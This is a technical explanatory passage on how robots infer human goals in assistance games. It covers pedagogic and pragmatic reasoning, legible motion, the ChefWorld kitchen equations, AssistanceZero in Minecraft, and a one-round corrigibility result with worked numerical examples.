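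The robot's confidence can still change what it does. Suppose it will take a short cut over the lawn unless it is at least 75 per cent sure that this is forbidden. After seeing her on the pavement, a literal robot would cut across and a pragmatic robot would go round. If she had been walking to work and not trying to teach, the pragmatic robot's extra caution would have no basis.

The numbers also depend on how carefully she picks the clearer route. In Milli and Dragan's illustration, the pedagogic human always takes the grass when it is allowed, so a robot that expects this would treat her taking the pavement as proof that the grass is forbidden. The result is nearly the same if we add the exponent α from the teaching model and set it to 5. She then takes the pavement only once in 244 walks when grass is allowed, and the pragmatic robot's belief in "forbidden" rises to 99.6 per cent after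 a single level of teaching.

### What else could she have done?

Her walking on the pavement is informative only because she could have walked on the grass. If a locked fence surrounds the lawn, she takes the pavement whatever the rule is, and the robot's belief should stay at 1/2 at every level. Researchers call the actions available to her the *choice set*.

Adding an option that reveals nothing about the grass can still change what the robot infers. If there is also a gravel path, always allowed and just as convenient, a literal human uses all three routes equally when grass is allowed, and the pavement and gravel equally when it isn't. After seeing her on the pavement, the literal robot now assigns a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.67 to grass being forbidden, and the pragmatic robot assigns 0.69 instead of 0.80. Her walk is the same, but avoiding the grass is weaker evidence that it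 is forbidden when she has two other routes to choose from.

The infants who watched an adult switch on a light with her head seem to have considered what else she could have done. In the model by Ho and colleagues, using her head when her hands are free suggests that using the head matters, while doing so when she is clutching a blanket shows only that she wants the light on. An infant who takes the action as a demonstration draws either conclusion more strongly.

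Language works the same way. Degen reports that people find "some" a less natural description of a small number of things when words like "two" and "three" are available.

A robot usually has to guess the choice set from what its sensors show, and a wrong guess misleads a pragmatic robot more than a literal one. If a pragmatic robot overlooks the fence, it ends up 80 per cent sure of a rule it has learned nothing about, while a literal robot that makes the same mistake ends up 67 per cent sure.

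### Who is thinking about whom

Psychologists count these layers as orders of theory of mind. Persiani and Hellström's *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* gives "Bob thinks that Alice thinks X" as an example of *first-order* theory of mind and "Carl thinks that Bob thinks that Alice thinks X" as one of *second-order*. A literal robot needs only first-order theory of mind, because it infers what the human wants. A pedagogic human needs second-order, because she considers what the robot will think she wants. By the same count, a pragmatic robot needs third-order, because it considers what she expects a robot to conclude about her.

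A robot can also move in a way that shows people its goal. When a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand close together, the most direct path may leave a bystander unsure which cup it is heading for until the last moment. If the arm swings wide of the other cup, she can tell earlier. Roboticists call such movement *legible*. Here the robot is in the role of the pedagogic human, and the person watching is in that of the literal robot. According to Persiani and Hellström, earlier experiments by Anca Dragan and others found that people preferred working with a robot arm that moved legibly.

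Legibility depends on what the observer believes, which may differ from the robot's own information. Persiani and Hellström describe a scout robot searching a building while a commander follows it on a map. The robot can detect obstacles that the map does not show. It climbs over some of them to stay away from rooms the commander might mistake for its destination, because an easier route would look more ambiguous on the map.

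Acting clearly can be less efficient, for robots as for human teachers. In a set of block-stacking problems, the clearest plans that Persiani and Hellström found scored 2.4 times as high for legibility as the shortest plans, but they were also 6.2 times as long, partly because the planner could keep adding clarity by repeating loops of actions. The trade-off was better in a set of kitchen tasks, where plans were 43 per cent more legible and 26 per cent longer. In a set of intrusion-detection problems, legibility did not improve. The planner therefore needs a penalty for length, but a high penalty made it return to plans about as short and as ambiguous as the ones it started with. Persiani and Hellström measured legibility with a simulated observer, so these figures do not show how clear the plans would be to people.

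### When to stop

The recursion has no natural end, so a designer has to decide how far to take it. One option is *level-k reasoning*, which stops at a fixed level and has each agent respond to a partner who reasons one step less. Ho and colleagues stop at the pragmatic observer for most purposes, and cite economics research which found that such models predict behaviour well with only a few layers.

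The other option is to continue until another round changes nothing. Mathematicians call the result a *fixed point*, and Shafto and colleagues' equations describe one. Nobody has to choose a level, and teacher and learner each have a correct idea of what the other is doing. Milli and Dragan cite a proof that the process always converges when the options are discrete, as they are in the grass example. In that example, each round adds 2 to the denominator of the human's chance of taking the pavement when grass is allowed, so the chance falls from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/6 and slowly approaches zero. Starting from the literal robot, it takes 49 more rounds for the robot's belief in "forbidden" to pass 99 per cent.

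There may also be more than one fixed point. Suppose two equally good pavements run round the lawn, one to the left and one to the right, and the fence is locked. A person and a robot could settle on a code in which left means grass is allowed and right means it is forbidden, but the reverse code would work just as well. Picking a side at random and conveying nothing is also a fixed point, and they reach it if they start from literal behaviour, because she has no ordinary reason to prefer either side. Shafto and colleagues deal with this by specifying how examples would arise if nobody were teaching, and starting the calculation from there. For actions, the starting point is literal behaviour. The robot therefore can't learn anything about her objective from an action that serves every objective equally well, unless the two have already agreed on a code.

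Milli and Dragan say that deeper recursion is, in theory, always better for both human and robot. But both must go deeper together, and a real person may not have done so. At the fixed point in the grass example, the robot takes one walk on the pavement as proof of a ban. If the person walked there only to keep her shoes dry and crosses the lawn the next day, the robot has seen two actions that no single rule allows, and Bayes' rule gives no answer. A robot that stops at level 1 would go from 80 per cent sure of a ban to certain that there isn't one.

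People may not carry out the recursion in their heads. Shafto and colleagues stress that their equations describe what good teachers and learners end up doing, and that some simpler mental process might produce the same behavior.

### Artificial teachers and learners

Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, tested these ideas on two simulated robot arms, a teacher and a learner, with three coloured blocks and 35 possible goals. Suppose the green block is next to the red one, the blue block is further away, and the teacher wants to show "blue next to green". If the teacher moves the blue block to the green one, blue also ends up near red, and the goal is unclear. Moving the green block to the blue one instead leaves the red block behind and makes the goal obvious.

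Each arm inferred goals by inverse planning, working out which goal would have led it to make the same movements itself. Some teachers received extra training in which they earned a bonus whenever they reached a goal and could then recognise that goal from their own movements. This taught them to move in ways that distinguished one goal from another. In 500 situations chosen because two goals were easy to confuse, ordinary teachers gave ambiguous demonstrations 64 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for teachers with the extra training.

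Some learners had the same bonus. Each learner watched a demonstration, guessed the goal and found out whether the guess was right. It kept only the demonstrations whose goals it had guessed correctly, and also practised by itself. The table shows how often learners identified the teacher's goal and how often they reached a goal when tested.

| Extra training for | Goal identified, 100 demonstrations per goal | Goal reached, 100 per goal | Goal identified, 1,000 per goal | Goal reached, 1,000 per goal |
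|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30.9% | 50.2% | 75.3% | 93.3% |
| Teacher only | 49.6% | 62.7% | 80.0% | 94.5% |
| Learner only | 61.3% | 84.8% | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Both | 69.2% | 89.4% | 84.7% | 97.1% |

The extra training made a large difference when there were few demonstrations and a small one when there were many. This matters for robots that learn from people, because people will rarely give a thousand demonstrations of each goal.

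Caselles-Dupré and colleagues call the learners with extra training pragmatic, but unlike the pragmatic robot in the grass example, these learners do not assume that the teacher is trying to be clear. With 100 demonstrations per goal, the training doubled their success at identifying goals even when the teacher had no extra training and so wasn't trying to be clear. This is probably because a learner that moves differently for each goal has a more precise model for interpreting someone else's movements. The experiment supports clear teaching and careful inference, but it does not test whether a robot benefits from assuming that it is being taught.

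Neither arm had a model of the other, though Caselles-Dupré and colleagues suggested adding one in future work. By contrast, the legible planner by Persiani and Hellström works out how its plans would look to a particular observer. Both studies used artificial partners whose reasoning the researchers had designed, so the two sides could understand each other much more easily than a robot and a person could.

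## Teaching as a by-product of wanting help

Someone cooking dinner with a robot wants it to understand her only so that it can help make dinner. The teachers modelled by Shafto and colleagues want only for the learner to reach the right idea. Fisac and colleagues adopted the mathematics of that model but changed the aim. The human in their model tries to get the best result for herself and the robot together, and she informs the robot only because an informed robot helps more.

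The human doesn't always behave like a teacher. In the game with paperclips and staples, she didn't correct a small error by the robot because the robot was already giving her the help she wanted.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proved that a best pair of strategies exists, but that pair suits perfectly rational players. Fisac and colleagues looked for a solution that allows for human mistakes.

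### Four linked equations

The solution centres on Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ), the total reward the human and robot can expect if the world is in state s, the robot's belief about the human's objective is b, she does a_H, the robot does a_R, and her actual objective is θ. In standard IRL, Q does not depend on b.

The first equation describes her choice:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

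This is the same Boltzmann rule, except that Q now also depends on the robot's belief. An action that clears up a misunderstanding can therefore have a high value even if it does nothing for the meal. The formula includes the robot's action because Fisac and colleagues let her see it before she chooses her own, on the grounds that people can usually predict what a robot will do once it starts to move.

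The second equation is Bayes' rule, with b′ as the robot's belief after it sees her action:

b′(θ) ∝ P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × b(θ)

A literal robot uses the same rule, but here the likelihood comes from the first equation.

The third equation gives the robot's best action, a_R*:

a_R* = arg max Σ b(θ) × P(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ)

The sum runs over every possible objective and every reply she might make, and "arg max" means the robot action that makes the sum largest. The robot does not know θ, so it averages over the possible objectives, weighting each by how likely it believes it to be. Q covers the rest of the task, so the average also counts the benefit of learning more later, and a move that keeps both meals possible can score higher than one that commits the pair to the likelier meal.

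The fourth is a *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of acting now as the immediate reward plus the value of carrying on from there:

Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ) = r(s, a_H, a_R; θ) + γ E[Q(s′, b′, a_H′, a_R′; θ)]

A prime (′) marks a value from the next turn, r is the immediate reward, and E is an average over what might happen next. The third equation gives the robot's next action, and the first gives hers.

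These equations are circular. The value of her action depends on what the robot will conclude from it. That conclusion depends on how likely she would be to take the action under each objective, which in turn depends on the action's value. The rule for updating beliefs therefore changes with the plan, whereas in an ordinary planning problem with hidden information it is fixed before planning starts.

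Fisac and colleagues deal with this by working backward from the last turn, a method called *backward dynamic programming*. Nothing follows the last turn, so Q there is just the immediate reward. On each earlier turn, the computer already has the value of every state and belief that could come next, so the only circular dependence left is between that turn's choice probabilities and its belief update. The computer has to find values for the two that are consistent with each other, which is a fixed point like the ones in the teaching model. Because beliefs vary continuously, Fisac and colleagues approximated the possible beliefs with a finite set in their first example.

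The result is a *pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium*, in which a pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot each have a correct model of the other.

### Soup or salad

Fisac and colleagues tested this in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. Salad needs chopped tomatoes, chopped spinach and toasted bread. The human and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast. They earn a reward only if they finish the meal the human wants, and she can't or won't tell the robot which meal that is.

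In one example, a person wants soup, but the robot initially believes that she wants salad. On her second turn she does nothing. A pedagogic person who wanted salad would have added spinach then, so a pragmatic robot takes her waiting as a sign that she wants soup, and they finish making it. A literal robot sees the same moves but fails to work out what she wants.

A smaller version with invented numbers shows why. The tomatoes are chopped and the bread is toasted. She can add spinach or wait, and then the robot makes the last move. If she adds spinach, the salad is finished and the robot leaves it alone. If she waits, the robot can add spinach to finish the salad or purée the tomatoes to finish the soup. The meal she wants is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. The robot starts 80 per cent sure that she wants salad, and β is 5.

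A literal robot assumes that she acts as if the robot already knew her objective. If she wanted salad, she would wait half the time, since the robot would add the spinach for her. If she wanted soup, she would wait 99.3 per cent of the time. When she waits, the robot therefore raises its probability that she wants soup from 20 per cent to (0.2 × 0.993) / (0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33 per cent. It still rates salad as more likely, so it adds spinach and spoils the soup.

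Now suppose that the robot will respond to a wait by puréeing the tomatoes. Someone who wants salad and knows this has a strong reason not to wait, and does so only 0.7 per cent of the time. The robot's belief in soup after a wait is therefore 97 per cent, and puréeing is indeed its best move. The supposition has confirmed itself, so this is a fixed point. (If she had only stopped to answer the phone, of course, the robot would have drawn a confident conclusion from nothing.)

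With β at 1, this solution disappears. Someone who wants soup is then only e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely to wait as someone who wants salad. The robot started out thinking salad four times as likely as soup, so it would still favor salad after a wait and add spinach. When people's choices are this noisy, it is hard for a robot to learn from them even if they are trying to be clear.

Doing nothing has no fixed meaning either. Malik and colleagues solved a similar game in which the person wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. If she wants soup, she adds tomatoes. If she wants the sandwich, she waits, because the recipes share ingredients and adding a shared one could mislead the robot. If she were cooking alone, waiting would waste a turn.

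Fisac and colleagues also solved ChefWorld with four recipes, to which the robot initially assigned equal probability. The table shows how often each pair made the right meal.

| Human's β | Literal human and literal robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

Even a perfect literal cook fails 29 per cent of the time, and a pedagogic cook with a β of only 2.5 does about as well. At β = 1, the two pairs perform about equally well.

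These differences are large, but the humans were simulated using the same model that the robot assumed, with the right value of β. The table therefore shows the benefit of pragmatic reading when the robot's model of the person is exactly correct. The comparison also changes the human and the robot together, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from clearer behaviour and how much from better interpretation.

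Malik and colleagues ran a small pilot in which 12 people each played a two-turn cooking game on a screen with both kinds of robot. They told participants that one robot was a "student" that expected to be taught and the other an "observer" that would learn by watching. Over all the games, the student robot was only marginally more successful (p = 0.08). It did significantly better with five possible recipes, but there was no clear difference with two, three or four. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the student robot.

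Many participants said they had behaved much the same with both robots, and one said she always picked ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes quickly. If so, they were teaching the observer robot too, and it failed to make full use of that teaching. This would support pragmatic interpretation, but the evidence is what a dozen people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, recalled of their own behaviour. Malik and colleagues call the study very preliminary.

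### What the two players must share

The equilibrium requires the human to know roughly what the robot believes. She can't see b, so Fisac and colleagues assume she can work it out from the robot's behaviour, and they treat her errors as part of the noise that β describes. That is reasonable for occasional errors, but not if she always overestimates how much the robot has understood.

Both players also have to start from the same prior. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) explain in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that if both know the starting probabilities, either of them can follow the moves and calculate the robot's current belief. In the small kitchen, suppose she thinks the robot is 80 per cent sure she wants salad when it is really 99.9 per cent sure. She waits, expecting this to be enough to show that she wants soup. Even if the robot gives the wait its full weight as a signal,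 its belief that she wants soup rises only to about 13 per cent, so it makes her a salad.

The third premise is that the person and the robot settle on the same equilibrium, and the small kitchen has more than one. Suppose that the robot adds spinach whenever she waits. She will then get salad whatever she does and whatever she wants, so she has no reason to prefer either action and picks one at random. The robot therefore learns nothing from her waiting and stays 80 per cent sure that she wants salad, so adding spinach is its best move. This solution is as consistent as the other one, but it is worse because nobody who wants soup ever gets it. The person can't leave it by herself, because the robot will add spinach even if she waits to signal soup.

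Fisac and colleagues give a simpler case, in which a person presses a red or a blue button to tell a robot whether to pick up a red object or a blue one. Most people would press the blue button for the blue object, but the reverse code works just as well if both partners use it, as with the two pavements round the lawn. If the person uses one code and the robot uses the other, the robot picks up the wrong object every time, and the person would do better with a robot that ignored the buttons and guessed.

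People are often good at choosing the same code without discussing it. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't arrange it. According to the American Economic Association, the popular answer was noon at Grand Central Station. In his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling called a solution that stands out as the natural choice a *focal point*.

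This leaves a robot's designer with a problem, because matching colours are obvious to a person but the four equations contain nothing about colour. What seems obvious also varies with time and place, so a rule that suits one household may not suit another. Fisac and colleagues say a competent robot will probably need some account of focal points, which they leave to future work.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest starting from literal behaviour, as in the grass example. Their method finds an equilibrium in one round of reasoning for some games. Starting from literal behaviour can't help with the buttons, because they have no ordinary use.

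### The cost of finding a solution

Even if all these premises hold, someone still has to compute the equilibrium. An assistance game can be turned into a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a planning problem in which something that matters is hidden from the planner, in this case θ. Solving POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means that every known general method can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their reduction to a modified POMDP does not make assistance games tractable in general.

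The first reduction, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, had another drawback. At each turn, the planner considered every complete rule for the human, such as "make bread if I want a sandwich and tomatoes if I want soup". With four actions and four possible recipes, there are 256 (4⁴) such rules, and the planner had to pair each one with each of the robot's actions. With six recipes, there are 4,096 rules.

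Malik and colleagues saw in 2018 that most of this work is unnecessary. The human knows her objective, and a planner that works backwards has already computed the robot's later response to anything she does. It can therefore calculate how good each of her actions is under each objective and determine her choice directly, without searching through the rules. With two ingredients and three recipes, this cut the time from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while theirs took 0.16 seconds. They proved that their method still finds the best solution, and showed that it can handle a noisy human as long as her choices depend on Q.

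Fisac's kitchen has three ingredients, and the largest games that Malik and colleagues solved had seven ingredients or about ten billion states. These are respectable sizes for a planning algorithm, but a robot in a house would face larger problems. In 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac still described planning over the robot's beliefs as requiring too much computation to do while the robot is working, even with the exponential reduction.

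### AssistanceZero

The largest increase in scale came when researchers stopped computing the human's side of the game. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets an assistance game in Minecraft. A person builds a house by following a blueprint, and an assistant that cannot see the blueprint tries to help. The pair gains a point for each block correctly placed or removed and loses a point for each mistake. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible objectives.

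Laidlaw and colleagues chose a model of the human in advance and kept it fixed, so only the assistant's behaviour had to be worked out. A standard reinforcement learning method, which learns from reward alone, still did poorly. Because an untrained assistant places most blocks wrongly, it first learned to place very few, and it ended up doing almost nothing. With several rounds of adjustments, it built 7 per cent of the house.

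AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to predict which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search program then uses these predictions to try out sequences of moves, much as AlphaZero does in chess. The assistant built 27 per cent of the house, and the simulated human needed 158 block actions instead of 200.

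The choice of human model mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions, half played alone and half with an experienced player as assistant, and compared eight models with what these people did. Two of the models simply pursued reward. One of these, which was approximately Boltzmann-rational, had finished 96 per cent of the house after five minutes, while real people had finished 42 per cent. Models that imitated the recordings predicted individual actions well but built too slowly, and the best predictor finished 17 per cent. A model that combined imitation with some planning finished 44 per cent.

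Assistants trained with the two reward-seeking models performed worst when paired with the other models. This casts doubt on the four equations' assumption that the human is Boltzmann-rational. The assumption may do little harm in a kitchen with four recipes, but a real builder making hundreds of moves wanders about, looks at things and places blocks in her own order, so an assistant that expects efficient work will misread her.

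Laidlaw and colleagues then had 16 new people try AssistanceZero, the assistant trained on the combined model. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate the human expert, and with the expert. Nobody knew which assistant was which. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert.

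Participants were impressed that the assistant would often remove the rest of the wrongly placed blocks after they broke one or two. Laidlaw and colleagues list this kind of learning from corrections, along with understanding pragmatic communication, among the behaviours that emerged without anyone programming them. But a person has an ordinary reason to remove a block from a wall that is too high, and a literal robot could learn the same thing from the removal.

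AssistanceZero is therefore good evidence that a robot can infer a complicated objective and act on it while still uncertain. It is much weaker evidence about teaching, because the simulated builder follows patterns learned from old recordings, whereas in the pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium the person adapts their behaviour to how the robot interprets it. Any teaching in those patterns comes from what the five people happened to do when they were recorded, and half of the time they had nobody to teach.

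### Learning a shared code by playing

The partners can also deal with multiple equilibria by finding one through trial and error. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that repeats many times. In each round the human learns her current objective and acts once, the assistant sees her action and responds once, and both see the reward. In the example with the red and blue buttons, an assistant that brings the wrong object gets a low reward and can try interpreting the buttons the opposite way next time.

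Two learners who both keep changing strategy may never settle, so the algorithms have the human plan for both partners but change her strategy rarely, while the assistant adapts quickly whenever she does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that over many rounds the pair will earn, on average, at least about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share in every game, unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. That limit concerns the hardest games, and a particular kitchen may be much easier.

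Agreeing on a code beforehand still helps. Without any agreement, halving the average shortfall from the guaranteed level takes roughly 16 times as many rounds. If the partners start with a code in which a string of her actions specifies a new strategy for the assistant, it takes only about four times as many.

A household robot would not fit this setting easily. The assistant sees the reward after every round, so a real robot would need an accurate score of how satisfied the human was each time. The human also has to follow a fairly elaborate algorithm of her own. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open the case of a long task with one unchanging objective, such as the one in ChefWorld.

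An obvious objection to all these kitchen examples is that the robot could ask the user what she wants. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, treat asking as a move in an assistance game, with a penalty for taking up the user's time. They too fix a model of the user in advance. Exact planning is intractable in their game, and they say that the methods of Malik's and Laidlaw's teams cannot handle objectives and messages in ordinary language. Their program, REVOIR, uses a language model to suggest what the user might want, simulates her answer to a possible question, and asks only if the expected improvement in the result exceeds the penalty.

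On a set of household tasks, with a separate language model playing the users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the users' preferences. An assistant specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. In a question-answering test where users could easily correct a wrong answer, REVOIR often found that asking first had no advantage over answering and being corrected.

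## Goals that a literal robot cannot be shown in time

In the small kitchen, the literal robot's belief that the cook wanted soup rose no higher than 33 per cent, and the robot spoiled her meal. A more careful cook would have done no better. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that a literal robot's belief can have an upper limit that holds however rational the human is, and they describe a class of tasks in which a pragmatic robot's belief exceeds that limit.

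Their example is a simple version of Tetris. A person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The person places the third block, and the robot sees where it went and places the fourth. Each block can go at the side of the stack or on top of it. If the person wants an L, one of the remaining blocks must go at the side and the other on top, in either order. The other shape she might want, the squat shape, has both blocks at the side and is only two blocks high.

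Each correct block earns the pair a point and each wrong one loses a point:

| Person's block, then robot's | Total if she wants the squat shape | Total if she wants the L |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

### The inference ceiling

If the person wants the squat shape, the side is the only good place for her block, and a perfectly rational person puts it there every time. If she wants the L, both places are equally good, because the robot can fill whichever one is left. A literal human then picks at random and puts her block at the side half the time.

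Let b be the probability that the robot gives to the squat shape before she moves. When it sees her block at the side, Bayes' rule changes this to

b / (b + (1 − b) × ½) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, the result is 0.4 / 1.2, or 1/3, which is the highest the robot's belief can go after a side placement. If the robot thought she was a little careless, and would find the right place for the squat shape only nine times in ten, its belief would reach only 0.31. Greater care can't raise it above 1/3, because someone who wants an L puts her block at the side half the time, however rational she is.

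At a probability of 1/3, the robot expects 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 points from putting its own block at the side and 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 from putting it on top, so it chooses the top and completes an L. If she had put her block on top instead, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the L and would have completed one by putting its block at the side, so she gets an L either way.

With enough evidence, the robot would come to consider the squat shape more likely. Each action as informative as this one doubles the odds in favour of that shape, so a robot that starts at 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) would need to see three of them. But she has only one block to place. In this game the literal robot fails anyone who wants the squat shape whenever b is below 1/3, because the probability it gives that shape after one block, 2b/(1 + b), is then less than one half.

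The same thing can happen with any action that is among the best for more than one goal. Suppose there are two possible goals, with k actions tied for best for the one she wants and m for the other, and the robot starts with belief b in the right goal. After an action that is among the best for both, a literal robot's belief in the right goal can be at most mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). In the block game, k is 1 and m is 2. The grass example has the same numbers, since the pavement is the only best route if the grass is forbidden and one of two if it isn't. The literal robot's belief there rose from 1/2 to 2/3, the maximum the formula allows.

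Because the formula counts actions, its result also depends on what the robot treats as a separate action. If the robot distinguishes three slightly different ways of putting a block on top, it will expect someone who wants an L to choose the side only one time in four, and a block at the side will raise its belief in the squat shape to 1/2 instead of 1/3. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) criticises the Boltzmann model for this. If a person can go round something by one path on the left or one on the right, the model predicts that she will go left half the time. If the right side has two more paths that are nearly the same as the one already there, the prediction falls to a quarter. A designer therefore has to merge equivalent placements before the ceiling means much.

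### From H0 to R3

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac number the people and robots in a single sequence. H0 is the literal human, R1 the literal robot, H2 the pedagogic human and R3 the pragmatic robot, and each number is the order of theory of mind that the player needs. (Milli and Dragan count in pairs, so H2 and R3 are both at their level 1.)

H2 chooses her action by predicting R1's response. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac assume that R1 usually makes the better move but sometimes the worse one, following the Boltzmann rule with its own rationality coefficient, β_R. In this example, β_R = 1 and b = 0.2. If H2 puts her block at the side, R1 estimates that the top is better by 0.67 points, so it will choose the side with probability 1 / (1 + e^0.67) = 0.34. If she puts her block on top, R1 infers with certainty that she wants an L. The side is then better by 2 points, and R1 will wrongly choose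 the top with probability 1 / (1 + e²) = 0.12.

She can now work out what each move is worth to her:

| Her block | Expected total if she wants the squat shape | Expected total if she wants the L |
|---|---|---|
| Side | 2 × 0.34 = 0.68 | 2 × 0.66 = 1.32 |
| Top | −2 × 0.12 = −0.24 | 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 |

The important change is in the last column. H0 did not care where her block went if she wanted an L, but H2 prefers the top, because then R1 is in no doubt and is less likely to make a mistake. If H2 is perfectly rational, she puts her block at the side only when she wants the squat shape. R3 knows this, so when it sees a block at the side, its belief in the squat shape rises from 0.2 to 1. It puts its own block there too, and the pair earn 2 points.

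### Why the imagined robot has to make mistakes

If R1 never made mistakes, it would always answer a block at the side with one on top, and a block on top with one at the side. Either way, a person who wanted the squat shape would get 0 points and one who wanted the L would get 2. H2 would then have no reason to prefer either move, so R3 could learn nothing from her choice. This is the bad solution from the small kitchen, where the robot adds spinach whatever the cook does and she stops trying to signal.

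Occasional mistakes break the ties, because R1 makes them more often when it is unsure. Only R1, the imagined robot, has to make mistakes. R3, the robot actually in the game, always makes the move it thinks best. If b is above 1/3, no mistakes are needed, because a block at the side is then enough to convince even R1 that she wants the squat shape.

A perfectly rational person acts on any difference in value, however small, so how unreliable R1 is does not matter to her, as long as R1 makes some mistakes and does not choose entirely at random. For anyone else, the size of the difference matters. The next table uses the same procedure with b = 0.2 and β_R = 1, and shows each robot's belief in the squat shape after it sees a block at the side.

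| Person's β | Literal robot (R1) | Pragmatic robot (R3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 33% | 71% |
| 10 | 33% | 95% |
| Perfectly rational | 33% | 100% |

Suppose the imagined robot is much more reliable, with β_R = 10. The difference in value between her two moves shrinks to about 0.0025 points, whichever shape she wants. A person with a β of 10 will hardly respond to that, so R3's belief rises only from 20 per cent to 20.4, which is worse than the literal robot manages. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that when b is below 1/3, the person's β has to grow exponentially with β_R to preserve the signal. Making R1 too unreliable also causes trouble, because if it chooses almost at random, someone who wants an L gains almost nothing by putting her block on top.

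The designer therefore has to pick a moderate value of β_R, which describes a robot that exists only in the person's imagination. The value would be hard to measure, and people may not imagine such a robot at all.

### When one action is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac say that an action has *pedagogic leverage* towards a goal if it is one of H2's best actions for that goal and none of H2's best actions for that goal is also a best action for another goal. In the block game, the side has leverage towards the squat shape and the top has leverage towards the L. They prove that when R3 sees such an action, its belief in the corresponding goal approaches 1 as the person's β grows without limit.

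Signalling a goal clearly can mean earning less. In the game with paperclips and staples, the human gave up 0.02 on her own turn to inform the robot. A game has *zero-cost pedagogy* if every possible goal has an action with leverage, and each of these actions still lets the pair earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The paperclip game doesn't meet this condition, but the block game does, because a block at the side can still lead to a perfect squat shape and a block on top can still lead to a perfect L.

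Games that have zero-cost pedagogy in the limit of perfect rationality are called *action-separable*. The main theorem is that in these games, H2 and R3 form an optimal pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium, the kind of solution that Fisac and colleagues computed from their four linked equations. One round of reasoning, starting from the literal robot, is enough to find it.

In the proof, H2 takes an action with leverage towards whatever the person wants, and R3 becomes certain of her goal. From then on, the robot acts as if it had always known it. Signalling loses no reward, so the pair earn as much as a team with no uncertainty could, which is the most any strategies can earn. The strategies form an equilibrium because both players receive the same reward. If either could gain by changing strategy alone, the pair would earn more than the maximum.

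The same reasoning gives an algorithm, *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response*. For each action the person could take, it works out what R1 would believe after seeing that action and how R1 would then respond, including any mistakes. It uses these responses to find H2's best actions for every goal. If two goals share a best action, or if one of these actions would reduce the total the pair could earn, the algorithm reports that the game is not action-separable and stops. Otherwise it returns a list that matches actions to goals, and the robot only has to look up the action it has seen.

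The running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions. For the blocks this is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. With 20 goals and 30 actions for each player it would be 18,000, which is trivial for a computer. The figure does not grow with the length of the task, so it seems to exclude the work of computing the value of each move for each known goal, which an ordinary planner would have to do first. That is much easier than planning over the robot's beliefs, but it still takes some computation in a long task.

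### Two meanings of "corrigible"

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call their robot *corrigible* because the person can convey any of the possible goals and have the robot achieve it, whatever the robot believed at the start. In a Princeton thesis on the same work, *One Step to Alignment*, Lazarski (2026) describes the robot as "responsive to correction". In this sense, the literal robot in the block game is incorrigible whenever b is below 1/3.

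The claim holds for any starting belief above zero, but it depends heavily on perfect rationality. Suppose the robot starts 99 per cent sure that she wants an L. If she is perfectly rational, one block at the side makes it certain that she wants the squat shape. If her β is 5 and β_R is 1, the same block raises its belief in the squat shape only from 1 per cent to 1.9, slightly less than the literal robot's ceiling of 2 per cent. Her β would have to be about 270 before R3 thought the squat shape more likely than the L. An ordinary person would therefore find it hardest to correct a robot in a single move when the robot is most confident of the wrong goal.

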